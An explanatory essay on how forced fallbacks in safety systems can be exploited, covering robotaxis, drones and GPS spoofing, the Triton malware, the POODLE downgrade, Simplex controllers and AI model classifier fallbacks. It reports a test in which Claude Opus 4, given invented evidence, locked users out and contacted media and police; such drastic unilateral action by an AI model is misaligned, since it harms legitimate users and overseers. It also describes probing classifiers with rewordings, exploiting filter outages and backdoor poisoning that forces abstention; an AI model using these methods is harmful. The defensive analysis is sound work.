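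Regulation 157 allows a manufacturer to declare a maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in about 35 metres, and the traffic behind it is probably slow as well. A stationary car in a live lane is much more dangerous on a fast motorway.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 paper, argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different failures. A fully working car that reaches the edge of its service area could drive to a car park. One that has lost a side sensor might pull onto the shoulder, and one that cannot steer would have to stop where it is. This keeps a small fault from causing a large disruption. Designers still have to test the lowest level, stopping in place, against an adversary, because someone who can cause serious faults can force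 the car into it.

### When pulling over caused the injury

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. This was an accident in which nobody was trying to trigger the manoeuvre.

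The engineering firm Exponent investigated the collision for the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report for Cruise appeared in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so it had no record of a person under the car. The car made its final stop only because one wheel was not turning as expected.

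After a collision, leaving the lane is usually safer than stopping in it, so Cruise's designers had reason to build that behavior into the car. But they were wrong to let the car move again before it had determined what it had hit and where the person was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay still after this kind of collision.

The early 2026 draft of the new UN global regulation called for "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026). A police officer at the scene would be such an agent. The Alliance, which represents carmakers, objected that the draft seemed to assume an agent would be nearby immediately. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance makes an exception for a vehicle that has to be moved before anyone can verify that its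 driving system works. An agent may also drive the vehicle manually.

A rule that keeps a car still after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but it does less well on the forced-fallback test, because a robber can stop the car and its passengers by deliberately bumping it. Robbers already do this to human drivers, and police often advise drivers who suspect a trap to drive on to a busy place. A driverless car cannot safely follow that advice while someone might be underneath it.

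The car should still stay put by default, because moving could kill the person it has hit. Its designers can shorten the wait by giving it sensors that cover the areas underneath and close around it. Trained remote staff could then check the images, speak to the passengers and authorise a slow move. Their order would need strong authentication, like any other command to move.

### Drones that lose contact

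A drone in flight cannot pull over like a car, so manufacturers have to decide what it will do when it loses contact with the pilot. They publish this behavior so that pilots can plan around it. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, lets pilots choose whether the drone hovers, lands or returns to its take-off point. The open-source flight programs PX4 and ArduPilot offer similar choices.

An adversary can exploit a drone's failsafe whether it hovers, lands or returns home. Hovering keeps the drone in one place until its battery runs low and it has to come down. Landing ends the flight sooner, but there may be a crowd or a river underneath, and anyone nearby can take the drone and its recordings. Returning home saves the drone but may lead an observer to the pilot, and it works only if the drone can determine its position.

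*Tractor Beam* (Noh et al., 2019) studied drones' failsafe responses from the perspective of people defending a site against an intruding drone. Much anti-drone equipment disrupts a drone's signals. If the drone responds by hovering, it stays above the place the defenders want to protect, so the paper examined whether false satellite-navigation signals could lead it away instead.

"Tractor Beam: Safe-hijacking of Consumer Drones with Adaptive GPS Spoofing" examines what consumer drones do when satellite navigation fails and when it returns, and groups the drones by their behaviour. It then devises a hijacking strategy for each group. In field experiments and simulations on four popular models, these strategies moved the drones in a chosen direction. The attack depends on predicting the fallback, and being able to predict it would also help a thief.

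Iran may have done something similar in 2011, when it captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his country had cut the drone's communications and then misled its navigation so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence does not establish which account is correct.

Satellite navigation is a weak fallback for a drone that has lost its radio link, because satellite signals are also exposed to attack and the adversary may already control them. Designers can reduce the danger by checking the satellite position against other instruments, such as motion sensors and cameras. In good light, some newer DJI drones can use their cameras to retrace a recorded route without satellite signals.

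Authentication has also improved. In July 2025 Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that lets a receiver check whether navigation messages come from Galileo. This stops an attacker from inventing messages but doesn't prevent jamming, and someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals may still mislead a receiver.

Pilots can also avoid revealing their own position. PX4 and ArduPilot let them set safe return points for a drone away from both the crowd and the launch site, though an observer who learns of one in advance could wait there.

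Failsafe software may also not work as documented. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) turned the documentation of three flight programs, including PX4 and ArduPilot, into precise rules. Their tool, *PGFuzz*, then searched for inputs that made the programs break those rules and found 156 previously unknown bugs. In one example, the software could release a parachute in conditions where it should not. An adversary who has tested the drone can therefore know what it will do better than a pilot who plans around the published fallback.

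### The shutdown that exposed the Triton intruders

An unwanted shutdown can also work against the adversary. In 2017 intruders broke into the network of a refinery in Saudi Arabia and used malware, which investigators called Triton, to tamper with its safety controllers. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut down a process when something such as pressure becomes dangerous.

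FireEye, a security company that responded to the incident, described it in December 2017. The intruders had reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and tried to install their own code from there. Each controller ran its program on redundant processors, which checked that their copies agreed. When a check failed, some controllers entered a safe state and shut the process down. The owner then investigated and found the malware.

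FireEye thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident. They could have stopped the plant much more simply, yet they kept trying to get working code into the controllers. This suggested that they wanted to cause physical damage, which the controllers would normally have prevented.

Under the forced-fallback test, the shutdown harmed the owner, who lost production and had to restart a complex plant. It gave the intruders nothing they could not already get, and it revealed their presence. If the controllers had failed open, the refinery would have kept running with its last protection under the intruders' control. Failing closed was clearly better, even though the intruders could trigger a shutdown at will.

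However, a shutdown exposes an attack only if someone looks for its cause. The refinery had also shut down in June 2017. Engineers examined the equipment but found no sign of an attack, E&E News reported in 2019, and the intruders stayed in the network until the August shutdown led to a wider investigation. Owners can learn more from a shutdown if they save the controller's memory and logs before restarting it and consider sabotage as a possible cause from the start.

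A simple precaution could have blocked the tampering. The controllers had a physical key switch that remote intruders could not turn, even with stolen passwords, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, advises customers to use that position only while changing the program.

### Inaction as a model's fallback

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should become passive and not resist shutdown if it has "strong evidence" that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority. Examples include theft of the model and an attempt by someone at Anthropic to train it without authorisation. The same fallback applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes.

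In all these cases, Claude should become "safely passive and non-participatory" and should not resist retraining. Under the constitution, Claude should therefore either work under legitimate oversight or avoid influencing events, including its own future training.

The forced-fallback test helps explain this choice. Suppose somebody falsely convinces Claude that thieves have stolen it. A passive model stops helping, which inconveniences its rightful users. If its fallback were to delete the supposed thieves' files or lock them out, the same lie could make Claude do this to its rightful users.

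Models have acted on false evidence during testing. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's testing, describes scenarios in which testers gave the model invented evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to computer systems and an instruction to act boldly. The model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out or emailing the media and the police. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

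Even a fairly reliable model that fights back against takeovers would mostly attack its legitimate owners if false alarms were common. Suppose only one in 1,000 convincing reports of a takeover is true. To justify the 999 mistaken attacks, the model would have to do at least 999 times as much good in the real case as it did harm in each false one. A passive model would also do some harm in the 999 false cases, but usually only by interrupting a task.

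If the theft is real, a passive model does not expose the thieves or prevent them from trying something else. It also does not actively oppose misconduct within Anthropic. The constitution acknowledges that ruling out such action will sometimes rule out the right action, and that the losses may not be small. Anthropic accepts these losses because people cannot yet verify a model's motives and judgment well enough to rely on them in an emergency.

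Stopping a model in the middle of a task can also do damage. An agent that stops while moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Developers can prevent this by having ordinary software treat each transfer as a single step that either finishes or undoes itself. The agent can then stop at any point without losing records, whether the alarm was real or false.

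## Falling back to a simpler or weaker system

Shutting a system down also stops its useful work, so designers often prefer to fall back to a simpler system that can continue it. For example, a shop whose card reader loses its connection may keep accepting cards without checking them with the bank. Honest customers can still pay, and the shop probably loses little if the fault is an accident. But a thief with a stolen card would benefit from the fault, because the simpler mode skips the check that would have caught the card.

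A simpler fallback system is often older or has fewer parts, and it may lack protections that the main system has. An adversary who can force a switch to the fallback can then attack the weaker system.

### Web browsers and POODLE

Browsers encrypt their connections to websites using a shared set of rules, or protocol. One such protocol, SSL 3.0, dates from 1996, and by 2014 several versions of its successor, TLS, had replaced it for most purposes. A browser and a server normally agree on the newest version both support, and they can detect any tampering with this negotiation. However, bugs in some servers made them break off the connection when a browser offered a version they did not know. Browser makers worked around the bugs by having the browser retry with progressively older versions until one worked.

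Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) showed in *This POODLE Bites* how an attacker could exploit these retries. A connection may fail because the server is old, the network has a glitch, or somebody is interfering, and the browser reacted the same way in every case. Someone who controlled the network could therefore make each attempt fail until the browser resorted to SSL 3.0. That protocol had a weakness with no reasonable workaround, which let the attacker recover secrets such as the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website. With a stolen cookie, the attacker could use the victim's account.

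The POODLE attack would work even if both the browser and the server supported the latest encryption. When Google announced the flaw in October 2014, Möller (2014) wrote in *This POODLE bites* that nearly all browsers still accepted SSL 3.0.

One remedy was for the browser to signal to the server that it is retrying a failed connection. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) defines the standard. If a browser offers TLS 1.2 and the connection fails, it tries again with TLS 1.1 and includes the signal. A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.1 proceeds as usual, so browsers can still fall back when connecting to older servers. If the server supports TLS 1.2, it refuses the connection because the fallback should not have been needed.

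The signal is published in the standard and is the same for everyone, so it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement without needing its own key. An attacker gains nothing by deleting it from the message, because the two ends compare their records of the opening messages before they exchange any data. The attacker can still make connections fail, but anyone who controls the network could already do that by cutting them off.

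Honest users face a small inconvenience after a real glitch, because an updated server will refuse the browser's retry with an older protocol version, and the browser then has to try again with its newest one. When a website runs on many servers, a browser may reach an old server first and an updated one on the retry, so Moeller and Langley advise operators to install the new software on every server before switching on the newer protocol.

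The signal protects a connection only if both ends use it. Otherwise, the attack remains possible as long as both ends still accept SSL 3.0. Removing SSL 3.0 from either end prevents the attack but cuts off anyone who depends on the old protocol. Chrome had supported the signal since February 2014, and on the day of the announcement Google began testing a version that would no longer fall back to SSL 3.0. Möller acknowledged that this would break some sites and said Google hoped to remove the protocol from Chrome and its other client software within months.

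The signal was useful mainly during the changeover. Moeller and Langley wrote that it was no substitute for servers that negotiate versions properly. In 2021, the internet's standards body retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and declared Moeller and Langley's standard obsolete in the same document.

### Ransomware in Safe Mode

Windows can start in Safe Mode, which loads only the most basic software so that a user can remove whatever is making the computer crash. Security software often doesn't run in this mode.

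Criminals have taken advantage of this. Andrew Brandt's *Snatch ransomware reboots PCs into Safe Mode to bypass protection* describes attacks that the security company Sophos investigated in 2019. The attackers' ransomware restarted a victim's computer in Safe Mode, then encrypted the files so that the attackers could demand money for restoring them. Sophos said in *Report Details Changing Snatch TTPs, including Rebooting PCs into Safe Mode* (2019) that it believed the technique was new. *#StopRansomware*, a joint advisory from CISA and the FBI that draws on investigations up to June 2023, reports that the technique was still in use years later.

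The browser attack needed only control of the network, but these criminals had already broken into the computers and taken over administrators' accounts. They sometimes spent up to three months inside a victim's network before starting the encryption. They also tried to disable antivirus programs directly, so Safe Mode was one of several ways around the protection. Blocking Safe Mode would still leave the intruders with an administrator's powers.

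CISA and the FBI ask software makers to design their products so that attackers cannot use Safe Mode to escape detection. The obvious way is to run security software in Safe Mode too, but sometimes the security software itself needs repair. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many administrators fixed them by starting Safe Mode and deleting the faulty file. If CrowdStrike's software had loaded in Safe Mode, it might have crashed the computers there too.

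A compromise is to keep the protection on in Safe Mode unless someone at the machine turns it off. Like the key switch on the refinery's safety controllers, this would stop a remote intruder. It is less practical for a company with thousands of computers in distant data centres, which would need some other strongly authenticated way to repair them.

### The Simplex architecture

In both cases, the fallback had less protection than the main system. Engineers can instead make the fallback the better-protected of the two. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over when there is danger. A monitor switches between them.

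In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can let the fast program try first, while preventing it from adding, changing or deleting any item. Checking that the list is in order is quick and easy, and if the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, and someone who sabotages the fast program can only delay it.

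A moving machine is harder to check than a list, because the monitor often can't determine whether a command is the right one. It can still check whether the simple controller could recover from the result. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control rules of the older 747. The main controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the second could also handle.

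Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the switching rule an exact form. Let h be a measure of how much room the simple controller has left. As long as h is above zero, the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Let λ be the most that h could shrink before the monitor's next check, whatever the complex controller does. The simple controller takes over when

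h < λ,

and the complex controller gets the machine back only when

h > mλ, where m is greater than 1.

For example, suppose a rover approaches a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second and needs 1 metre to stop, and h is the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so λ is 0.2 metres and the simple controller must take over when the wall is less than 1.2 metres away. If the monitor waited until the distance was exactly 1 metre, the rover could be only 0.8 metres away at the next check and would hit the wall. With m set to 5, the complex controller resumes only when h exceeds 1 metre, which means the wall is more than 2 metres away. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

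This design does well on the forced-fallback test because the simple controller is safe whatever caused the switch. An adversary who forces the switch usually gets a slower or clumsier machine. That may still be a serious loss, since a car can avoid every collision and still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this kind of research has mainly dealt with local dangers such as collisions. It proposes that systems also check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

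Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes one school that puts most of the work into verifying the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup's safety. Its example of a backup is a system that takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and performs a preset manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. If the backup isn't verified, an attacker who forces the switch could put the machine in a worse position, as happened with the browsers.

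### What the Simplex guarantee assumes

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. A fault in the underlying operating system could stop both at once. Sha also requires that they run on time and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them.

These conditions are hard to meet when the complex controller is a neural network, which typically needs a large operating system and a lot of outside code. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divided one computer into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network. The other ran the monitor and the simple controller and handled the sensors and motors, so an intruder who took over the neural network's part could not command the machine directly. If the network's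 output was dangerous or late, the simple controller took over. The researchers tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, where it coped with unsafe behaviour by the neural network.

An intruder can compromise even a simple, trusted controller. *S3A* (2012) cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. It proposes a monitor that watches both the computer and the machine it controls, so that suspicious behaviour in the software can also trigger a switch. Watching both gives the monitor more chances to catch an intruder, but it probably also gives an adversary more ways to force the switch.

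False measurements are a more basic problem. If the rover's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the monitor can allow for this by switching at 1.5 metres instead of 1.2. But if an adversary can make the sensor report any distance, no margin is large enough. A reading that is too short causes an unnecessary switch, which the design can tolerate, but one that is too long breaks the guarantee by keeping the complex controller in charge as the rover approaches the wall.

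*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies this problem in software that controls mobile phone networks. It examines the conditions under which a monitor can still evaluate the switching rule while an adversary corrupts its measurements. In practice, the monitor needs some measurements that the adversary cannot corrupt.

The guarantee can also depend on other machines. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a group of robots will stay safe if every robot follows the scheme and senses its neighbours accurately. If an adversary adds a robot that doesn't follow the scheme, the proof no longer applies.

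### How Claude Fable falls back

Anthropic's Claude Fable models use roughly the same arrangement. Classifiers act as the monitor, Fable is the complex system, and a less capable Claude model takes over when a classifier fires. The resemblance to Simplex is only partial. Nobody can yet prove that a language model is safe the way engineers can verify a simple controller, and the classifiers make mistakes.

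Fable's classifiers look for offensive hacking, for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, for a narrow range of work on building advanced language models, and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic sends blocked requests to different models depending on the subject:

| Subject of the request | Model that takes over | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
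| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, every fallback went to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Hacking requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers that would pass many of them on to Opus 4.8 anyway.

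Anthropic doesn't say explicitly why attempts to extract reasoning have no fallback, but it classes them as distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. A weaker model can give a less dangerous answer to a question about viruses, but it has no comparable answer to a request for Fable's private reasoning, and Anthropic also wants to protect the weaker model's own reasoning. Honest developers can trigger this block by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output. Anthropic advises them to change the prompt instead of retrying, and to ask for a short explanation or use the official feature that summarises the model's reasoning.

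In Anthropic's own apps the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or choose another model.

Developers who connect their own software to Fable receive only the refusal unless they set up the fallback. With the fallback set up, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other. At launch, streamed answers lacked this marker if the block came before the first word, though they still named the model. Anthropic has since added it. The company had also planned to weaken some answers without telling the user, but replaced that plan with a visible switch within days of the launch.

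### Fable's false positives

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer a day later.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defends its broad filter. The company had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and harmful requests in biology can look like ordinary research. Making a vaccine, for instance, can require growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The fallback made the filter more tolerable because most people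 who triggered it by mistake still got an answer.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define what to block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fallbacks fell most for questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork.

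The 85% figure measures how often the model switches, which users notice, but not how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The classifier still has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. It also deliberately blocks professional work in fields such as toxicology, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

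The company checks who some of these professionals are instead of judging each request by its wording alone. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to certain Claude models with looser biology filters, and a similar programme covers defensive cybersecurity. This form of authentication has the same strengths and weaknesses as a railway's keys. It helps honest researchers whose work looks dangerous, but anyone who steals an approved account also gets the looser filters.

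### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable 5 launched, customers were not charged for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. This was fair to people blocked by mistake, but it also let adversaries try one wording after another without paying for attempts blocked at this stage.

Anthropic has since started charging for these blocks in biology, language model development and reasoning extraction. It says the charges are meant to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose these three categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity blocks remain free when they come before any output. Anthropic warns users to expect many of them, even though Fable can help with routine security work.

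Suppose each request costs two cents to process, and users pay that amount even for blocked requests. Someone who tries 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden biology question, all of them blocked, pays $200. A customer whom the classifier wrongly blocks once in 1,000 requests pays two cents for the blocked one. The charge falls much more heavily on the attacker, but $200 would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group. The charge probably does more to discourage casual probing.

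If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the text produced so far, whatever the subject, and also pays for the fallback model's answer. Switching models would normally add another charge, because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the start, while the old one had stored much of that work. Anthropic gives a credit for this, which at launch cut the price of the part the old model had stored from at least 125% of the normal input rate to 10%.

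The charges create a small problem when an outsider deliberately triggers a block. If an outsider's text on a web page causes a biology block, the customer pays for the blocked request and then for the Opus answer. The credit covers only the cost of moving the conversation. Anthropic could exempt blocks caused by outside text, but adversaries would then have a reason to put their own test requests in files and web pages.

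### Why forcing Fable to switch gains little

An attacker who forced a browser down to SSL 3.0 could read secrets that newer encryption would have protected. Forcing Fable to fall back to Opus doesn't help an attacker in this way, because Opus knows less about the guarded subjects. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user", so a would-be weapon maker who triggers the classifier on purpose gets a less useful model.

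The replacement models also have their own protections, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Opus 5 runs classifiers on every request and can block a request again or pass it to Opus 4.8, which has its own safety systems. Each step leads to a less capable model, and if the last one also declines, the user gets a refusal. The browsers' retries also stepped down, but they lost protection at each step.

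Anthropic also limits what can cause the switch. Browsers retried after any failed connection, including one that an attacker had interrupted. In the fallback system that Anthropic runs for developers, only a classifier's decision moves a request to another model. If Fable is overloaded or has a fault, the developer gets an error message. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the system fails closed. The fallback model must also be on an approved list, which for Fable 5 and 5.1 consists of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

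A forced switch hurts the honest user. If a programmer's assistant reads a file that trips the cybersecurity classifier, the programmer gets weaker help with an ordinary task, and the conversation stays on the weaker model afterwards. For developers who use Anthropic's fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the replacement for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals but makes the effect of a false positive last longer. The switch is inconvenient and sometimes expensive, but it doesn't give the adversary a dangerous capability.

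This reasoning applies only to protections that are at least as strong in the replacement as in the original. Opus may be safer than Fable on biology because it knows less, but we can't infer from that how well it protects a user's private files. A developer should test the fallback model on everything the application relies on, including protections unrelated to the classifier that fired. SSL 3.0 caused trouble because people kept it for compatibility long after they stopped trusting it for security.

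### Filters that stop filtering

Fable's fallback rules cover the case where a classifier is working and blocks something. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with a filter that fails open, meaning that content passes through unchecked when the filter is unavailable.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that checks both the request and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with optional checks for other problems. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The developer's program receives a success code and an error message indicating that the filter did not run. Microsoft has described the same behaviour for its wider range of models. Neither description mentions anyone exploiting it.

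The company doesn't explain the choice, but there are reasonable grounds for it. Many programs depend on these models, and most requests are harmless. If the filter failed closed, a brief fault would stop all those programs at once. Suppose the filter is unavailable for one request in 1,000, and one request in 1,000 would produce something harmful. If outages and harmful requests are unrelated, only about one request in a million is both harmful and unfiltered.

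Filter outages and harmful requests may be related, because an adversary who can tell that the filter is down has good reason to send harmful requests then. A visible error message lets a careful developer withhold an answer, but if the program passes the message on, a user could also learn from it that nothing is checking the answer.

Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. The right response depends on the application. A homework helper for children should withhold the answer, or run a second filter before showing it. An office tool that summarises meeting notes for its own staff could reasonably show the answer and record that the filter had not run. If a program displays text as the model writes it, a check at the end comes too late, so if it needs the filter, it has to hold the text back until the check is complete.

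Relying on an error message to detect a filtering failure is fragile. In Microsoft's example of an answer that passed the filter, the response contains no details about filtering, so a program that loses the error message, or looks for it under the wrong name, will treat an unfiltered answer as a clean one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests a better design, in which the filter attaches a confirmation to every answer it has checked and the program withholds any answer that lacks one.

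## Many fallbacks at once, repeated false alarms and recovery

If a classifier wrongly sends one programmer's request to a weaker model, the programmer gets slightly worse help for an hour, but if it does this to half of all requests, most customers are paying for a model they often don't get. Other fallbacks rely on something scarce, such as a person to answer questions or road space to stop in, and can break down when many systems use them at once. Designers who test a fallback one case at a time will miss both problems.

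### Forcing a model to abstain

Some image-recognition systems include a certifier, a program that tries to prove that small changes to an image could not have altered the model's answer. Let f(x) be the model's answer for an image x, and let S(x) be the set of images that differ from x by no more than a chosen amount. The certifier approves the answer if it can prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

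If the certifier finds no proof that the model's prediction is robust to small changes in the image, the model abstains and the system uses a fallback, such as a simpler model or a human reviewer. This protects against an adversary who has subtly altered the image. Fast certifiers sometimes miss a proof that exists, so a model may also abstain when nobody has tampered with the image.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an adversary could make a model abstain. They gave models a backdoor, a hidden flaw acquired in training that appears only when an image carries a particular mark. The certifier usually failed on marked images, but the models performed almost as well as before on unmarked ones, so an owner's tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

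In one test, adding poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the training data cut the share of marked images that the certifier could approve from 88.3% to 3.5%. The largest drop, 95 percentage points, came when the attacker controlled the whole training process, although the paper's abstract attributes it to poisoning 1% of the data. Two existing defences failed to detect the backdoor, and a third raised the approved share to only 38%.

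Those models recognised handwritten digits. Poisoning also worked on a model for traffic signs, where the approved share fell from 83% to 41%. Certifiers of that time coped badly with larger networks, so these percentages say little about current AI systems. The researchers' account of what a forced fallback costs is more general. If a model abstains in a fraction a of cases, the average usefulness of the system is

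total = (1 − a) × model + a × fallback.

Suppose the model scores 0.95 and the fallback 0.60. If the model abstains 2% of the time, the overall score is 0.943, and hardly anyone notices the fallback. If an adversary raises the abstention rate to 50%, the overall score falls to 0.775.

The cost of running the system can rise much faster than its usefulness falls. The system always runs the model first, so the average cost per case is the model's cost plus a times the fallback's cost. If the model costs 0.1 cents per case and a human reviewer costs a dollar, raising a from 0.02 to 0.5 increases the average cost from 2.1 cents to 50.1 cents, about 24 times as much, while usefulness falls by less than a fifth. The operator usually pays the extra cost, unless it charges users for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in some categories.

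Both formulas assume that the fallback works as well for the thousandth case as for the first, but human reviewers can't keep that up. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that sends programs to human reviewers when its malware detector abstains. An adversary who caused many abstentions could exhaust the reviewers and delay everyone's updates. The researchers concluded that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, and that designers should ideally prove a limit on how often anyone can force a model to abstain.

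An operator can also misuse abstention. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues showed that a dishonest institution could train a model to be artificially unsure about certain people, then cite that uncertainty to refuse them service. They proposed a cryptographic check that lets an auditor detect this without seeing the model.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

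Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

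Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymos entered the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo says that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car by hand in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63.

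The stops did harm that the 96% figure does not measure. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was the backup for cars that remote staff had not freed, and the same event overloaded it.

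Nobody attacked the cars, and most seem to have followed their rules. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

### How a short surge becomes a long wait

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can break down. Suppose 12 remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 720 an hour between them. At 600 requests an hour they keep up easily. If a power cut raises the number to 4,000, the backlog grows by 3,280 an hour. A request that arrives after one hour has 3,280 others ahead of it and waits

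3,280 / 720 ≈ 4.6 hours,

or about four and a half hours. Even if no more requests arrive, the workers need that long to catch up.

Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about 1.8 hours, which is still far too long for a car stopped in the middle of a junction. If the cars instead had information about the power cut and nine in ten no longer needed to send a request, there would be only 400 requests an hour, and the original staff could handle them all.

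The size of the fleet limits the queue in practice, because a car waiting for an answer does not usually need to ask another question. If 829 cars each had one request open, the last car would wait about 70 minutes, which is much less than four and a half hours but still long enough to block an ambulance.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some Waymos were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Staff who answered requests strictly in order of arrival could waste time on a car that had no room to move. Smith also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

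To address the queue, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, so it can react sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training.

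Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car in operation. In February, it had given a worldwide figure of about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but the average is a poor guide to whether there are enough workers in the worst hour.

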